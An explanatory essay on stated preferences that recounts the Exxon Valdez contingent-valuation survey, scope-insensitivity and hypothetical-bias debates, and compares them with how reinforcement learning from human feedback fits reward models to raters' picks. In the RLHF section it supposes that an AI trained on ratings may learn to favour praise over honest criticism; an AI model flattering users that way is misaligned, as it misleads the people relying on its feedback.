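# When stated preferences fail as a training signal for AI systems

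## What do a survey about an oil spill and a rating of a chatbot have in common?

AI developers train chatbots and other AI systems partly on people's judgments of how those systems behave. Usually, someone reads two replies to the same question and picks the better one. Developers collect many of these picks and adjust the AI until it writes more of the kind of reply that people picked. Whether people are glad to have the resulting AI depends on what the picks measure.

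Economists would call such a pick a stated preference, meaning what a person says they want or would choose when asked. A revealed preference is what an observer infers a person wants from that person's choices or actions. For example, a tenant states a preference by telling an interviewer that quiet streets matter, and reveals one by paying more rent to live on a quiet street.

For most of the twentieth century, economists preferred to infer what people value from what they do, such as how much rent they pay, rather than from what they say. *Constructing markets* (Banzhaf, 2017), a history of how environmental economists came to rely on surveys, recounts two of the reasons. Milton Friedman argued that people's own understanding of what they do need not match a scientific description of it. Paul Samuelson argued that selfish people would misstate how much they value a public good, which everybody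 shares, to sway the outcome. Both objections were well known by 1989, when an oil tanker ran aground in Alaska and economists had to decide whether survey answers could support a claim for billions of dollars.

### Values that leave no trace in behavior

Economists usually measure how much someone values a thing by willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to get a good or prevent a harm. They also use willingness to accept, the least a person would take as compensation for losing a good or bearing a harm. Shop sales show what people will pay for bread, and economists can value much environmental damage from observation too. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) explains that if oil kills fish, an assessor can multiply the lost catch by the market price and subtract the costs that the fishermen were spared. Motel owners can estimate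 their losses by comparing a bad season with a normal one. There is some evidence of a forest's value even if it charges no entrance fee, because visitors spend time and money getting there. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, economists worked out how to estimate demand from the distances people travel.

None of this helps with people who value a place but never visit it. Passive-use value is the value people place on something they never use or visit, such as a distant coastline. Resources' *Assessing Damages from the Valdez Oil Spill* traces it to a wish to keep natural places for future generations, or to a sense of stewardship. The amounts may be large. The economist Alan Randall, a defender of surveys, pointed out that remote and pristine places have few visitors almost by definition, but far more people support protecting them than will ever see them. Randall (1993), in *Passive-use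 values and contingent valuation*, also argued that ignoring such values would give companies a reason to move their riskiest work to the most pristine places, where an accident would cost them least.

But someone who cares about an Alaskan bay and stays home in Ohio doesn't buy anything or travel because of it. Arrow and Solow's panel found "neither obvious nor even subtle behavioral trails" to follow. Governments could leave the value they couldn't measure out of their analysis, or they could forbid the activity outright. Carson (2012) observes in *Contingent Valuation* that the first option in effect sets the value at zero and the second sets it without limit. The remaining option was to ask people how much they valued the bay.

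Contingent valuation is a survey method that asks what people would pay for something that has no market price. Robert Davis made the first real attempt in the early 1960s, for a Harvard dissertation on recreation in the Maine woods. He asked visitors whether they would still have come if the trip had cost a certain amount more, then raised the amount after a yes or lowered it after a no until the answer changed. He and a colleague, Jack Knetsch, later checked the answers roughly against an estimate based on travel costs and got similar results. They could do this because the respondents had traveled to the woods. Economists later applied the method to passive use, the value people place on something they don't use themselves, which is the one kind of value that can't be measured a second way.

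### The Exxon Valdez

On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound, in what was then the largest tanker spill in US waters. Few people used the area for recreation, so most of the public's loss, if there was one, had to be passive-use value. Later that year, in Ohio v. Department of the Interior, a federal appeals court ruled that the public could recover such losses from polluters if someone could measure them reliably.

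The State of Alaska paid for a survey to put a dollar value on the harm from the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues spent 18 months designing it, using focus groups and four pilot surveys (*Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, 2003). Interviewers then visited a random sample of American households. Each interview took about 40 minutes, nearly half of it spent explaining the spill and a plan to prevent another. Two large Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through Prince William Sound for ten years. The interviewer then asked whether the respondent would vote for the plan if it cost the household a certain amount in a one-time federal tax. The amount varied between households. At $10, 67 percent said they would vote for the plan, and at $120, 34 percent did. A follow-up question with a higher or lower amount narrowed the range of what each person would pay.

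Carson and colleagues estimated from these votes that the median household would pay about $30. They multiplied this by the roughly 90 million English-speaking households in the country to get $2.8 billion.

The researchers called this a lower bound, and it was one relative to other ways of reading the same answers. They counted "not sure" as a no, showed nobody a picture of an oiled bird, and used the median instead of their higher estimate of the mean, $97. The theoretically correct measure of harm already done is willingness to accept compensation, which is higher, but they asked about willingness to pay because people find it odd to be offered money for a public coastline and economists feared inflated answers. These choices made the total smaller, but they didn't address the critics' main objection, which was that a vote in an imaginary referendum may not measure willingness to pay at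 all.

A group of economists that included Daniel McFadden had put the value of lost recreational visits to the Sound at $3.8 million. The survey figure was more than 700 times as large, so nearly all of the public's claim rested on what people had told interviewers. The valuation could also affect whether a polluter had to restore a place. Randall notes that the law excused a polluter from restoration if the cost was "grossly disproportionate" to the place's value, and almost any serious restoration would look disproportionate next to $3.8 million.

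Exxon "organized an all-out assault on the method," according to *Fraught with Controversy* (Maas and Svorenčík, 2017), rather than hiring experts to produce a lower estimate, as a defendant in its position normally would. Randall reports that Exxon and the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, commissioned the consulting firm Cambridge Economics to test contingent valuation, and that the firm presented a group of studies at a public meeting in Washington in April 1992, while the industry was lobbying the White House. The researchers Exxon supported included McFadden, Peter Diamond, Jerry Hausman and William Desvousges, according to Banzhaf. In the best known of the studies, people offered about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a paper from the opposing side of the dispute, reports that several of the same researchers,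 along with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, later testified on behalf of oil and chemical companies.

Interested parties funded research on both sides, and people with ties to those sides wrote the histories. Carson, who has written much of the case for the method, led the survey that Alaska funded. Banzhaf discloses having worked at the Research Triangle Institute alongside some of the researchers Exxon supported. The Alaska team did not tell interviewers or respondents who the sponsor was. When interviewers asked respondents at the end to guess who was paying, 42 percent named Exxon or the oil companies and 23 percent named the government. Those who suspected Exxon did not give significantly different answers from the rest, which is decent evidence that respondents were not trying to please the sponsor. But the sponsor's interests could still have shaped the survey's design, as Exxon's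 could have shaped the studies it funded.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal agency that had to write damage rules for future spills, wanted a view from outside this dispute. It appointed a panel led by two Nobel laureates in economics, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, with three more economists and a survey researcher, Howard Schuman. The panel wasn't entirely outside the dispute, since Carson and colleagues thank both Solow and Schuman for comments on the Alaska study. The panel reported in January 1993 and gave the method qualified support.

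By then the case that had started the argument was over. According to the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill Trustee Council's *Settlement*, a federal court approved the terms on October 9, 1991. Exxon would pay the state and federal governments $900 million over ten years to end their civil claims, plus $100 million in criminal restitution and $25 million of a $150 million fine. The governments' claims never went to trial, so no judge decided whether the survey was good evidence.

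It is less clear whether the survey led Exxon to settle. Carson writes that the team shared its results with Exxon and that a settlement of "approximately $3 billion" followed. That figure is close to the survey's, but it includes about $2 billion that Exxon spent on response and restoration. Randall writes that the parties agreed before the valuation studies were complete. Both accounts could be true, because the questionnaire was ready by January 1991 and the final report, *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 1992), is dated November 1992. Exxon may have seen early figures in between, but that possibility isn't enough to conclude that the survey caused the settlement.

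### From household votes to chatbot ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a four-step method for training a model to produce outputs that score highly on a reward model fitted to people's judgments.

First, people called raters score or compare AI outputs to produce training or test data. Suppose a user asks for comments on a short story, and the AI drafts two replies, one full of praise and one explaining that the ending makes no sense. A rater reads both and picks one.

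Next, the developer fits a reward model, a second model that takes in a question and a reply and puts out a number predicting how highly people would score the reply. To get from picks to numbers, the developer needs an assumption about how people choose. The most common one, according to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, is that people choose the option they value more, but with some noise. For two replies A and B with scores r(A) and r(B), the rule is

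P(rater picks A) = exp(β·r(A)) / (exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B)))

where β stands for how reliably the rater's picks follow the scores. At β = 0 the rater is tossing a coin, and as β grows the better-scoring reply wins nearly every time. With β = 1, a reply that scores one point higher wins about 73 percent of the time. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until the picks that raters actually made become as probable as possible under this rule.

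The developer then trains the AI to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The reward model now replaces the raters, so no person needs to read these replies.

The last step is generalization. Users bring questions that no rater ever saw, and the AI answers them with the habits it picked up in training. Training is meant to work this way, but it also spreads flaws in the ratings. If raters favored praise when they judged comments on short stories, the AI may also favor praise when it comments on business plans. The Alaska team generalized only from some people to others, using the answers of about a thousand people to estimate how the rest of the country would answer the same question.

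RLHF with paid raters is only one way developers learn about people's preferences. Paid raters judge replies to questions that are mostly not their own, and they do not have to live with the answers. Users who did want the answer also rate replies, for instance with a thumbs-up button. Both kinds of rating are stated preferences. Developers can also observe revealed preferences in users' choices, such as which reply they keep, whether they continue the conversation, and whether they come back the next day. This evidence is abundant for chatbot users, unlike for people who care about a coast they will never visit. Designers of recommender systems, the software that selects posts and videos for a feed, already rely on it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that many papers in that field assume users find most rewarding whatever they are most likely to engage with.

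Public consultations most closely resemble the Alaska survey. A company or government asks people what rules an AI should follow, including when it deals with others. Like the escort ships, these rules would apply to everyone, and most respondents have never done anything that would let an observer infer their view.

The University of Stirling's *AI-megeddon*, a short note on survey design, has already compared the two fields. It treats people who evaluate AI output as survey respondents and warns that such tasks can systematically misrepresent what people prefer. Both practices assume that an answer reports a value the person already holds. When a respondent in Alaska's survey voted yes at $30 and no at $60, Carson and colleagues recorded that the most the household would pay lay somewhere between the two, which presupposes that the household had a maximum before the interview. The formula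 for raters likewise assumes that, although choices may vary, they vary around scores that existed before the rater began to read.

If people already hold a value before anyone asks about it, random error is manageable because it shrinks as more people answer. But if they work out the value only when asked, a larger sample just measures more precisely what that particular question brings out. Banzhaf notes that economists could not settle on whether to describe their surveys as "eliciting" values or "constructing" them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take the second view of the preferences that AI developers collect. In their account, people construct these preferences from reasons and from values that a reward score does not capture.

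## Why did people offer about the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000?

If people held a value before an interview, that value should depend on how much is at stake. Economists check this with a scope test, in which they ask separate groups to value different amounts of the same good and compare the answers. If a much larger amount raises the stated value little or not at all, they call the result scope insensitivity. The test doesn't require knowing the true value, and AI developers could run the same check on ratings.

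The bird study that Exxon supported is the best-known example of offers that barely change with the amount protected. Part of the result came from its questionnaire, which described even 200,000 birds as a small share of the population. Other surveys have found that offers rise more clearly with the amount protected, but economists still disagree about how much they should rise.

### What economic theory rules out

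Carson complained in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997) that people used "embedding" both for results that violate economic theory and for results that follow from it. An example about lakes shows the difference.

Suppose one group offers $30 to clean up a lake, and another offers $30 to clean up five lakes, including that one. This is called scope insensitivity. Economic theory rules out a lower offer for the five lakes, as long as people think clean lakes are good. It allows an equal offer only if the other four lakes are worth nothing to them.

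Now suppose the second group divides its $30 among the five lakes and gives $6 to the first one. That lake is worth $30 alone but $6 as part of the package. This is called the embedding effect. People value a good about the same alone as they value a larger package that contains it, so the value they give the good depends on whether it is offered alone or in the package. The two equal offers are hard to reconcile with theory, but theory allows a lake to be worth less to someone who is also getting four others.

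A sequence effect occurs when people value several goods one after another and offer less for those later in the list. Theory predicts this if people want more of each good as they get richer and if the goods can partly replace one another. Someone who has just agreed to pay for one lake has less money left and less need for a second. Carson reports that he and two colleagues showed that the drop can easily be large. He also notes that the effect reverses for willingness to accept compensation, where a later place in the list raises a good's value.

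*Valuing public goods* (Kahneman and Knetsch, 1992), the study that made embedding famous, was a short telephone survey. Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues (2001) report in *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation* that everyone heard the same description of public services, from education and roads to environmental services. One group then said what it would pay for better environmental services, how much of that should go to disaster preparedness, and how much to rescue equipment and trained personnel. Another group started with disaster preparedness, and a third valued only the rescue equipment and personnel. The table gives the mean offers, with medians in parentheses.

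| Good | Started with environmental services (66 people) | Started with disaster preparedness (78 people) | Rescue equipment and personnel only (74 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $135.91 ($50) | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29.06 ($10) | $151.60 ($50) | |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14.12 ($1) | $74.65 ($16) | $122.64 ($25) |

The bottom row shows that the mean offer for rescue equipment and personnel fell from $122.64 when people valued these alone to $14.12 when they first valued two larger goods that included them. Theory predicts a fall, though perhaps not such a steep one.

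The scope test compares the mean amounts each group offered for the good it heard about first, which were $135.91, $151.60 and $122.64. Kahneman and Knetsch found no significant difference between these means and concluded that the size of the good had no discernible effect. But Carson, following earlier critics, points out that people who valued environmental services had little reason to think the phrase covered disaster preparedness, so they may not have been valuing a larger version of the same good. The median offer for disaster preparedness was also twice the median for rescue equipment and personnel. The study is therefore poor evidence that people ignore scope, though it is decent evidence that the way a good is packaged changes the value people put on it.

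Kahneman and Knetsch also repeated an older finding, which became a standard criticism of contingent valuation. They wrote that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more in taxes to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than to protect those in one small region. Carson checked the graph in which Kahneman had first presented this result and read off a difference of about 50 percent. Nobody had published a statistical test of it. Fifty percent is more than "slightly," but it is far less than the difference in the number of lakes, so people can look at the same graph and disagree about whether respondents noticed the size of the good.

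### Birds in oil ponds

In the bird study, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues gave questionnaires to shoppers in Atlanta malls (*Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation*, 2010, a reprint of a 1992 monograph). Migratory birds were mistaking uncovered oil ponds for water and drowning in them, and nets over the ponds would prevent this. The nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, depending on the version of the questionnaire. The mean offers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. The mean offer works out to 4 cents a bird for 2,000 birds and less than a twentieth of a cent a bird for 200,000.

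Arrow and colleagues, the panel that advised the government on surveys, accepted that each additional bird might be worth less than the one before. But they found it hard to explain why people would pay a substantial sum for the first 2,000 birds and almost nothing for the next 198,000.

The questionnaire also told respondents what share of the bird population was at risk. The 2,000 birds were "much less than 1%," the 20,000 were "less than 1%," and the 200,000 were "about 2%." Carson argues that many professional ecologists would have answered the same way given this information, since all three losses are small relative to the population. This is a good explanation for respondents who cared about the survival of the species, but a weaker one for those who cared about birds suffering in oil, because the largest loss still involved a hundred times as many birds as the smallest.

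Michael Hanemann, who helped design the Alaska survey, later repeated the bird study in the same shopping-mall setting. One group read that 1 percent of the population was at risk and the other read 10 percent. Carson reports that willingness to pay differed by a sizeable and statistically significant amount. So shoppers do respond to the share at risk when they can see whether it is large or small. The experiment doesn't show how they would have responded to bare numbers of birds.

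A few very large answers also affect the results. David Schkade and John Payne gave the bird questionnaire to 87 people and asked them to think aloud. As the number of birds increased, the mean offers were $84, $62 and $122. When Carson dropped the two largest answers, the means rose steadily, from $54 to $62 to $88. Carson also trimmed the extreme answers in the original study. Offers then rose with the share of birds saved, though still not at every step. Carson concedes that the study probably counts as evidence of insensitivity for anyone willing to rely on a quick survey in a mall.

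Carson's main reply was that most other surveys had produced different results. He listed more than 30 split-sample tests, which ask different groups about different amounts of a good, in which people offered significantly more for the larger amount. The goods included waiting times in Britain's health service, debris on distant beaches and the survival of sea turtles. Nineteen of the studies involved goods with substantial passive-use value. In two large face-to-face surveys, one about deposits of the pesticide DDT off Los Angeles and one about the Kakadu Conservation Zone in Australia, people offered nearly twice as much for the larger good.

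The Los Angeles result is weaker than it looks. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, point out that the smaller program helped two obscure species of fish, and the larger one helped the same fish plus bald eagles and peregrine falcons. People may have offered more for the larger program because they like eagles, regardless of how many species it covered. The Kakadu survey compared two levels of impact on one area, so this objection doesn't obviously apply to it.

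A list of successes doesn't show how often surveys fail, and attempts to count the failures have produced different results. Heberlein and colleagues found that four of 22 studies from Carson's review failed outright and two had mixed results. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) reviewed the wider literature in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation* and, according to one of their critics, found that just over a third of studies passed.

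In *They doth protest too much, methinks*, Whitehead (2024) objects to counting a study as "mixed" when its authors had openly reported that the result depended on the statistical model. But Whitehead also describes submitting a paper that showed which models did and did not produce a scope effect. A referee called this analysis "nonsense," and the published version contained only one model, which passed the scope test. If other journals have treated authors the same way, published pass rates are too high.

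The evidence now shows that survey respondents sometimes take scope into account. It is harder to establish whether they respond to it enough, because a large sample can make even a tiny difference statistically significant.

### How much more is enough?

Kahneman and colleagues describe an unpublished study of drinking water in which the risk of death grew about 600-fold and willingness to pay rose from $3.78 to $15.23. That difference would pass a scope test, but they regard it as far too small to make economic sense.

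Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, treats this as a question of economic significance, which he measures by scope elasticity, the percentage change in willingness to pay for each 1 percent change in the amount of the good. At an elasticity of 0, the amount makes no difference to what people offer, while at 1 they offer twice as much for twice the good. At 0.2, doubling the amount raises offers by about 15 percent, so people who offered $80 for 2,000 birds would have offered about $200 for 200,000.

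Each elasticity below is the logarithm of the factor by which offers rose, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the good increased. The first row uses the bird study, the next three use figures that Kahneman and colleagues report, and the last uses Carson's reanalysis of a study that Exxon supported.

| What grew | Increase in the good | Increase in offers | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
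| Birds saved from oil ponds | 100 times | 1.1 times | 0.02 |
| Wilderness areas protected, by number | 57 times | 1.28 times | 0.06 |
| Risk of death from drinking water | about 600 times | 4 times | 0.22 |
| Road injuries prevented | 3 times | 1.29 times | 0.23 |
| Wilderness protected, by acreage | about 10 times | 2.8 times | 0.44 |

The bird study is an outlier even among the critics' own examples. The last row compares one very large wilderness area with all 57 in the region, and its elasticity depends heavily on the unit of measurement. It is 0.44 when measured in acres but would be 0.25 if measured by the number of areas.

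Researchers don't agree on a minimum acceptable response to scope. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, report that some accept any elasticity reliably above zero, while others have suggested thresholds of 0.2 or 0.5. Whitehead calls the 0.2 cutoff questionable and notes that it appears in a book whose chapters were nearly all funded by BP, the oil company responsible for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill. Lopes and Kipperberg also cite a proof that people with well-behaved preferences can respond to scope by an arbitrarily small amount, so theory doesn't set a minimum either. Kahneman and colleagues therefore go too far if they mean that no standard preferences could produce the drinking-water result, though they can still argue that the preferences required would be strange.

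Critics wanted a test that didn't depend on anyone's sense of what is plausible, so they proposed an adding-up test. Suppose a household would pay at most $30 for program A. By definition, paying $30 and getting A leaves the household exactly as well off as before. Suppose that, after paying for and receiving A, it would pay at most $25 for program B. Paying this too leaves it as well off as it was at the start, so $55 must be the most it would pay for both. If people asked to value both programs together offer $35, the survey fails the test.

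These numbers would pass a scope test, since $35 for both programs is more than $30 for one. Declining value cannot explain the failure, because the $25 already reflects any drop in B's value to people who already have A.

Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?*, wrote that they knew of no survey that had passed such a test. They thought the respondents had no preferences to report, so better questionnaires were unlikely to help. Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless*, still considered embedding and scope the problems least likely to be solved.

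Carson replies that the test is very hard to put into a questionnaire. To value B correctly, respondents have to imagine that they already have A and have already paid for it. Some versions of the test also assume that people care only about the final number of birds, so that saving a bird from oil is worth the same to them as hatching a new one.

Carson's most interesting reply is that people also fail the test with things they buy all the time. In *Does Part-Whole Bias Exist?*, Bateman, Munro and colleagues (1997) used vouchers for parts of a restaurant meal and a procedure that gave people a reason to state their true values. The values of the parts consistently added up to more than the value of the whole. Carson says that the subjects were students and the goods were coffee and pizza. In *When proven economic theory falls flat on its face*, a newspaper column about voucher experiments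 by the same group, Coyle (1996) describes a main course and a dessert at a pizza restaurant, and says that subjects stood by their answers even after the researchers pointed out the inconsistency.

If people fail the test with pizza too, then failing it doesn't show that surveys are worse than purchases, and the failure can't be explained by reasons that apply only to unfamiliar goods or to questions with no real money at stake. But adding survey values together is still no safer. A restaurant can sell desserts without knowing whether its customers' values add up. A court that relied on a survey would have to decide whether an oil spill damaged one coast or twenty bays, and pricing the bays separately could produce a larger bill for the same spill.

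Carson recommends asking about the whole package whenever the policy covers the whole package. This worked for the Alaska survey, which described a single plan, but it doesn't settle how many other problems respondents should have in mind. Arrow and colleagues doubted that the average household would really pay $50, or even $5, to prevent each oil spill and each case of polluted groundwater that a survey might describe, because the total could take up much of its income. In one study that Kahneman and colleagues cite, people offered $85 for protection from oil spills off Alaska when they considered it alone, but 29 cents when they first valued environmental programs in general and then divided up the money. Theory predicts that the value will fall, but a court can't use it to choose between the two figures.

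The Deepwater Horizon spill revived the argument. Desvousges, Mathews and Train had already reported in 2012 that the size of the response could be judged in only three scope studies, and that it was too small in all three. One was a survey by David Chapman and colleagues that had passed the usual scope test. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, replied that the critics had misinterpreted their study.

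The critics then ran their own adding-up test, with funding from BP, and reported it in *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality* (Desvousges, Mathews and Train, 2015). They asked people to value a package of water improvements and each part of it, assuming the earlier parts were already in place. The values for the parts did not sum to the value for the package. They concluded that either the survey had not drawn out truthful answers or people's true preferences did not fit standard theory.

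Whitehead, who had worked as a consultant for the State of Florida on damage from the same spill, has disputed this ever since. Whitehead (2017) argued that the survey did not follow the theory it was meant to test. In a 2020 comment he argued that the data were poor, and Desvousges and colleagues replied with a list of 12 mistakes. In a 2024 paper, Whitehead admits one of them, a faulty comparison of confidence intervals, and redoes the calculation. The parts now add up to $1,114, which falls inside the 95 percent interval for the whole package ($234 to $2,062), so Whitehead says the data can't show a failure.

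The 2015 survey is too noisy to show whether people's values for the parts of a package add up to their value for the whole. In a version of the test that uses medians, Whitehead's interval for the whole package runs from $54 to $9,558, and almost any sum of the parts would fit inside it. In places, the share of respondents willing to pay went up as the cost went up. The restaurant vouchers are therefore better evidence that people's values can fail the adding-up test.

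### Why offers might barely rise

Kahneman and Knetsch thought people were paying for moral satisfaction, which economists call the warm glow of giving. A person who offers $25 to save birds feels about equally generous however many birds it would save. Arrow and colleagues noted that answers to open-ended questions often look like charitable giving, where people give nothing to most causes and a sizeable sum to a few. If surveys are picking this up, asking about willingness to pay is no longer the cautious choice it was in Alaska, because the offers would include the pleasure of giving, which an oil company doesn't owe anyone.

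Carson answers that economists don't normally ask why people want things. If a household really would pay $30, then the program is worth $30 to it, whatever the motive. He also notes that the theory of warm glow concerns voluntary gifts, while many surveys ask about taxes. If warm glow is responsible, insensitivity should therefore be strongest when people imagine donating and should weaken when everyone has to pay. *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (Baron and Greene, 1996) reports 11 experiments whose results were generally inconsistent with warm glow, and also with the idea that people set aside a fixed budget for each type of cause. Baron and Greene favored an explanation based on prominence, in which people answer mostly from whichever feature of the question stands out. Warm glow also doesn't easily explain the restaurant voucher results, since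 few people feel they are doing good when they buy dessert.

Kahneman later moved to an explanation that has less to do with morality. In the 1999 paper, he and his colleagues suggest that the bird question brings to mind a picture of one exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil. People react to the picture and express the strength of that reaction in dollars. The number of birds isn't in the picture, so it has little influence unless something draws attention to it. He and his colleagues report the same pattern when people judge an unpleasant medical procedure mostly by how bad a typical moment was, and hardly at all by how long it lasted.

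Unlike simple insensitivity, this explanation predicts that when people do notice the amount, they add it on as one more feature instead of multiplying by it. Kahneman and Ritov told people that the population of a species in a nature preserve had fallen, varying the species and the percentage decline. Some participants rated how important the problem was, and others said how much of a $40 contribution they would redirect to that species. A steeper decline raised the answers by nearly the same amount for popular and unpopular species. If people had valued each animal, it would have raised their answers more for the species they loved.

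That is good evidence for the image explanation, although it comes from people who saw several cases and could compare them. The explanation is harder to test with a single scope survey, because Kahneman and colleagues call inadequate sensitivity inevitable but also expect some response whenever a number is easy to recognize as large or small. Hanemann's comparison of 1 percent with 10 percent therefore fits their explanation as well as Carson's view.

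Economists find declining marginal value the most natural explanation. In a study of giant pandas that Lopes and Kipperberg cite, people would pay 72 cents a hectare for the first five hectares of habitat and virtually nothing for another hectare once there were 200. A survey that asked only about large areas would have found no response to scope, even though respondents cared about area. The same could be true of birds if most of the value lay in saving the first 2,000. Asking about much smaller numbers would test this. If people also offered $80 to save 20 birds, marginal value would have to fall almost immediately, and the image explanation would become more likely.

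People may also doubt that a large program will be delivered. In a Kentucky survey on Carson's list, respondents valued preserving all of the state's horse farms less than preserving 75 percent of them, probably because they found the complete plan implausible. Such doubts can make a large program worth no more to people than a small one they expect to work. Researchers can check for this by asking respondents how likely each program is to succeed.

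Sometimes people don't want more. In a California survey, respondents valued two successive rises in Mono Lake's level highly and a third much less, because the third would have toppled many of the lake's famous mineral towers. Carson suggests that people might similarly welcome a modest increase in wolves and dislike a large one. In such cases, equal offers for a small and a large program would show that respondents had paid attention.

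Lopes and Kipperberg tested several of these explanations on one survey, which asked Norwegians what they would pay to prevent an Arctic oil spill of one of four sizes. Mean willingness to pay was 1,086 kroner for the small spill and 1,869 for the very large one, the only statistically significant difference between any two sizes. Willingness to pay was more sensitive to spill size when they accounted for how likely respondents thought the program was to work, and when they excluded some people based on their answers to follow-up questions.

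This supports the idea that doubts about delivery can hide a response to scope. But Lopes and Kipperberg made these adjustments after collecting the data, and their literature review lists 13 possible explanations for insensitivity. With that many, a researcher can explain away almost any failed test. The adjustments would be more convincing if researchers chose them before seeing the answers and applied them to surveys that passed the test as well as those that failed.

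## Do people pay what they say they would pay?

People don't have to pay what they offer in a survey, so their offers could be too high even if the offers rise sensibly with the amount of the good. Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice is real. *Behavioral Anomalies in Contingent Values and Actual Choices* (2016), a review that compares surveys with real decisions, quotes Anthony Scott's verdict from 1965: "Ask a hypothetical question and you get a hypothetical answer." It traces economists' worry about this bias to Howard Bowen in 1943, before contingent valuation existed.

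There is rarely a record of what people would pay for a public good, so researchers compare survey answers with something else people did, such as giving to charity, buying fruit, traveling to a lake or voting on a tax. The results depend heavily on which behavior they choose. Survey answers overstate donations, are slightly lower than estimates based on travel and house prices, and predict votes well.

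### Promises and payments

The panel led by Arrow and Solow discussed two tests that used donations. In Norway, Seip and Strand asked people what they would pay to join an environmental organization, then gave some of them the chance to contribute. The stated amounts were significantly higher than the real ones. In Montana, Duffield and Patterson asked one sample whether they would give money to keep water flowing in two rivers where rare fish spawn, and asked another sample for real donations. More people replied, and more were willing to give, when the question was hypothetical. The hypothetical survey was wrong mainly about how many people would give, since those who gave real money gave about as much as people in the first sample said they would.

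Arrow and colleagues concluded from these studies that surveys are likely to overstate what people would pay. They also discussed a study of strawberries, which avoids the complications of charity. In that study, Dickie, Fisher and Gerking compared what people said they would buy with what they bought. Diamond, Hausman and two colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that the survey overstated demand at each price, by as much as 50 percent. Arrow and colleagues thought a more careful survey might have done better, and pointed out that an estimate can be consistently too high and still be informative about demand.

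Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, pooled 28 studies that asked for stated and real payments in the same way. Across 83 comparisons, the median ratio of stated to real payment was 1.35, though a few very large ratios made the mean much higher. A newer analysis, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, uses 462 observations from 87 studies and finds that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two. The two figures may be closer than they look, because a few extreme studies can raise an average substantially while barely changing the median.

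If the Alaska survey overstated willingness to pay by a factor of 1.35, its $2.8 billion estimate should have been about $2.1 billion, and if the factor was two, $1.4 billion. Even the lower figure is far more than the estimated loss of recreation, so correcting for hypothetical bias of an ordinary size would have reduced Exxon's bill, but most of it would still have been for other losses. It isn't clear that either factor applies to a tax vote about a distant coast, since the ratio varies so much from study to study.

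### Markets and ballots

Carson and three colleagues collected 616 comparisons, from 83 studies, between survey estimates and values that economists had inferred from behavior. The behavior included trips to fishing sites, purchases of houses near an amenity, and spending to avoid a harm. In these comparisons, the survey estimates were lower on average. The mean ratio of survey estimate to inferred value was 0.89, with a 95 percent interval of 0.81 to 0.96, and the median was 0.75.

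This is decent evidence that surveys don't always inflate values, but neither number in such a ratio directly measures the true value. Estimates based on travel costs depend on assumptions too, such as how many people would still visit at a price higher than anyone in the data paid. Carson also found clear publication bias. Most published ratios are either close to one or very large, as if economists had expected one or the other, and people on either side can find studies to cite. The comparisons cover only goods that people use.

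Ballots are a closer match for the Alaska survey, because a tax that passes applies to everyone. The village of North Scituate, Rhode Island, was considering a public water supply and commissioned a survey to find out whether a referendum was worth holding. In *Is hypothetical bias universal?*, Johnston (2006) compared the answers with the binding vote that followed. Poe and Vossler (2012) report in *Consequentiality and contingent values* that 48.4 percent of survey responses favored the project at $250 a quarter, the estimated cost to each household, and 45.7 percent of voters approved it. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The villagers answered the survey before anyone had scheduled a vote, so they weren't just repeating a decision they made during a campaign.

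Only a few such comparisons exist in the United States, but Carson says the others also show close agreement. The surveys even understate support when researchers count "don't know" as a no, as the Alaska team did.

### When honesty is the best strategy

Carson, Theodore Groves and Mark Machina think these results differ because the questions create different incentives, an argument they set out in a paper in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000). Their argument begins with consequentiality, the respondent's belief that the answer may affect what happens and what they will have to bear. Someone who believes this should give the answer most likely to bring about the outcome they prefer, which may be the truth or a lie, depending on how the question is set up.

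Suppose a survey asks whether a household would vote for the escort ships at a tax of $30. A household that values the ships at $50 gains $20 if the plan passes. Saying yes makes that more likely, so it should say yes. A household that values the ships at $20 would lose $10, so it should say no. Neither household can do better by lying, and neither has to guess what others will say. Economists call a question with this property incentive compatible.

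A referendum can give people reasons to be honest even if it isn't binding, as long as the government becomes more likely to act as the share of yes answers rises. A sample of the public can also take the place of the whole electorate. Carson, Groves and Machina therefore think a survey can give people the same reasons to be honest as a referendum.

But this works only if the government can make everyone pay when the plan goes ahead, and if the choice is take-it-or-leave-it, with no effect on later offers. In many areas, a school board whose budget is voted down can propose only a smaller one. A voter who would accept the first budget but prefers a smaller one then has a reason to vote no.

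Respondents also have to believe what the survey tells them. If the stated price is $30 but a respondent expects the government to overrun its costs and charge $60, an honest answer reflects whether they would pay $60, but the researcher will record it as whether they would pay $30.

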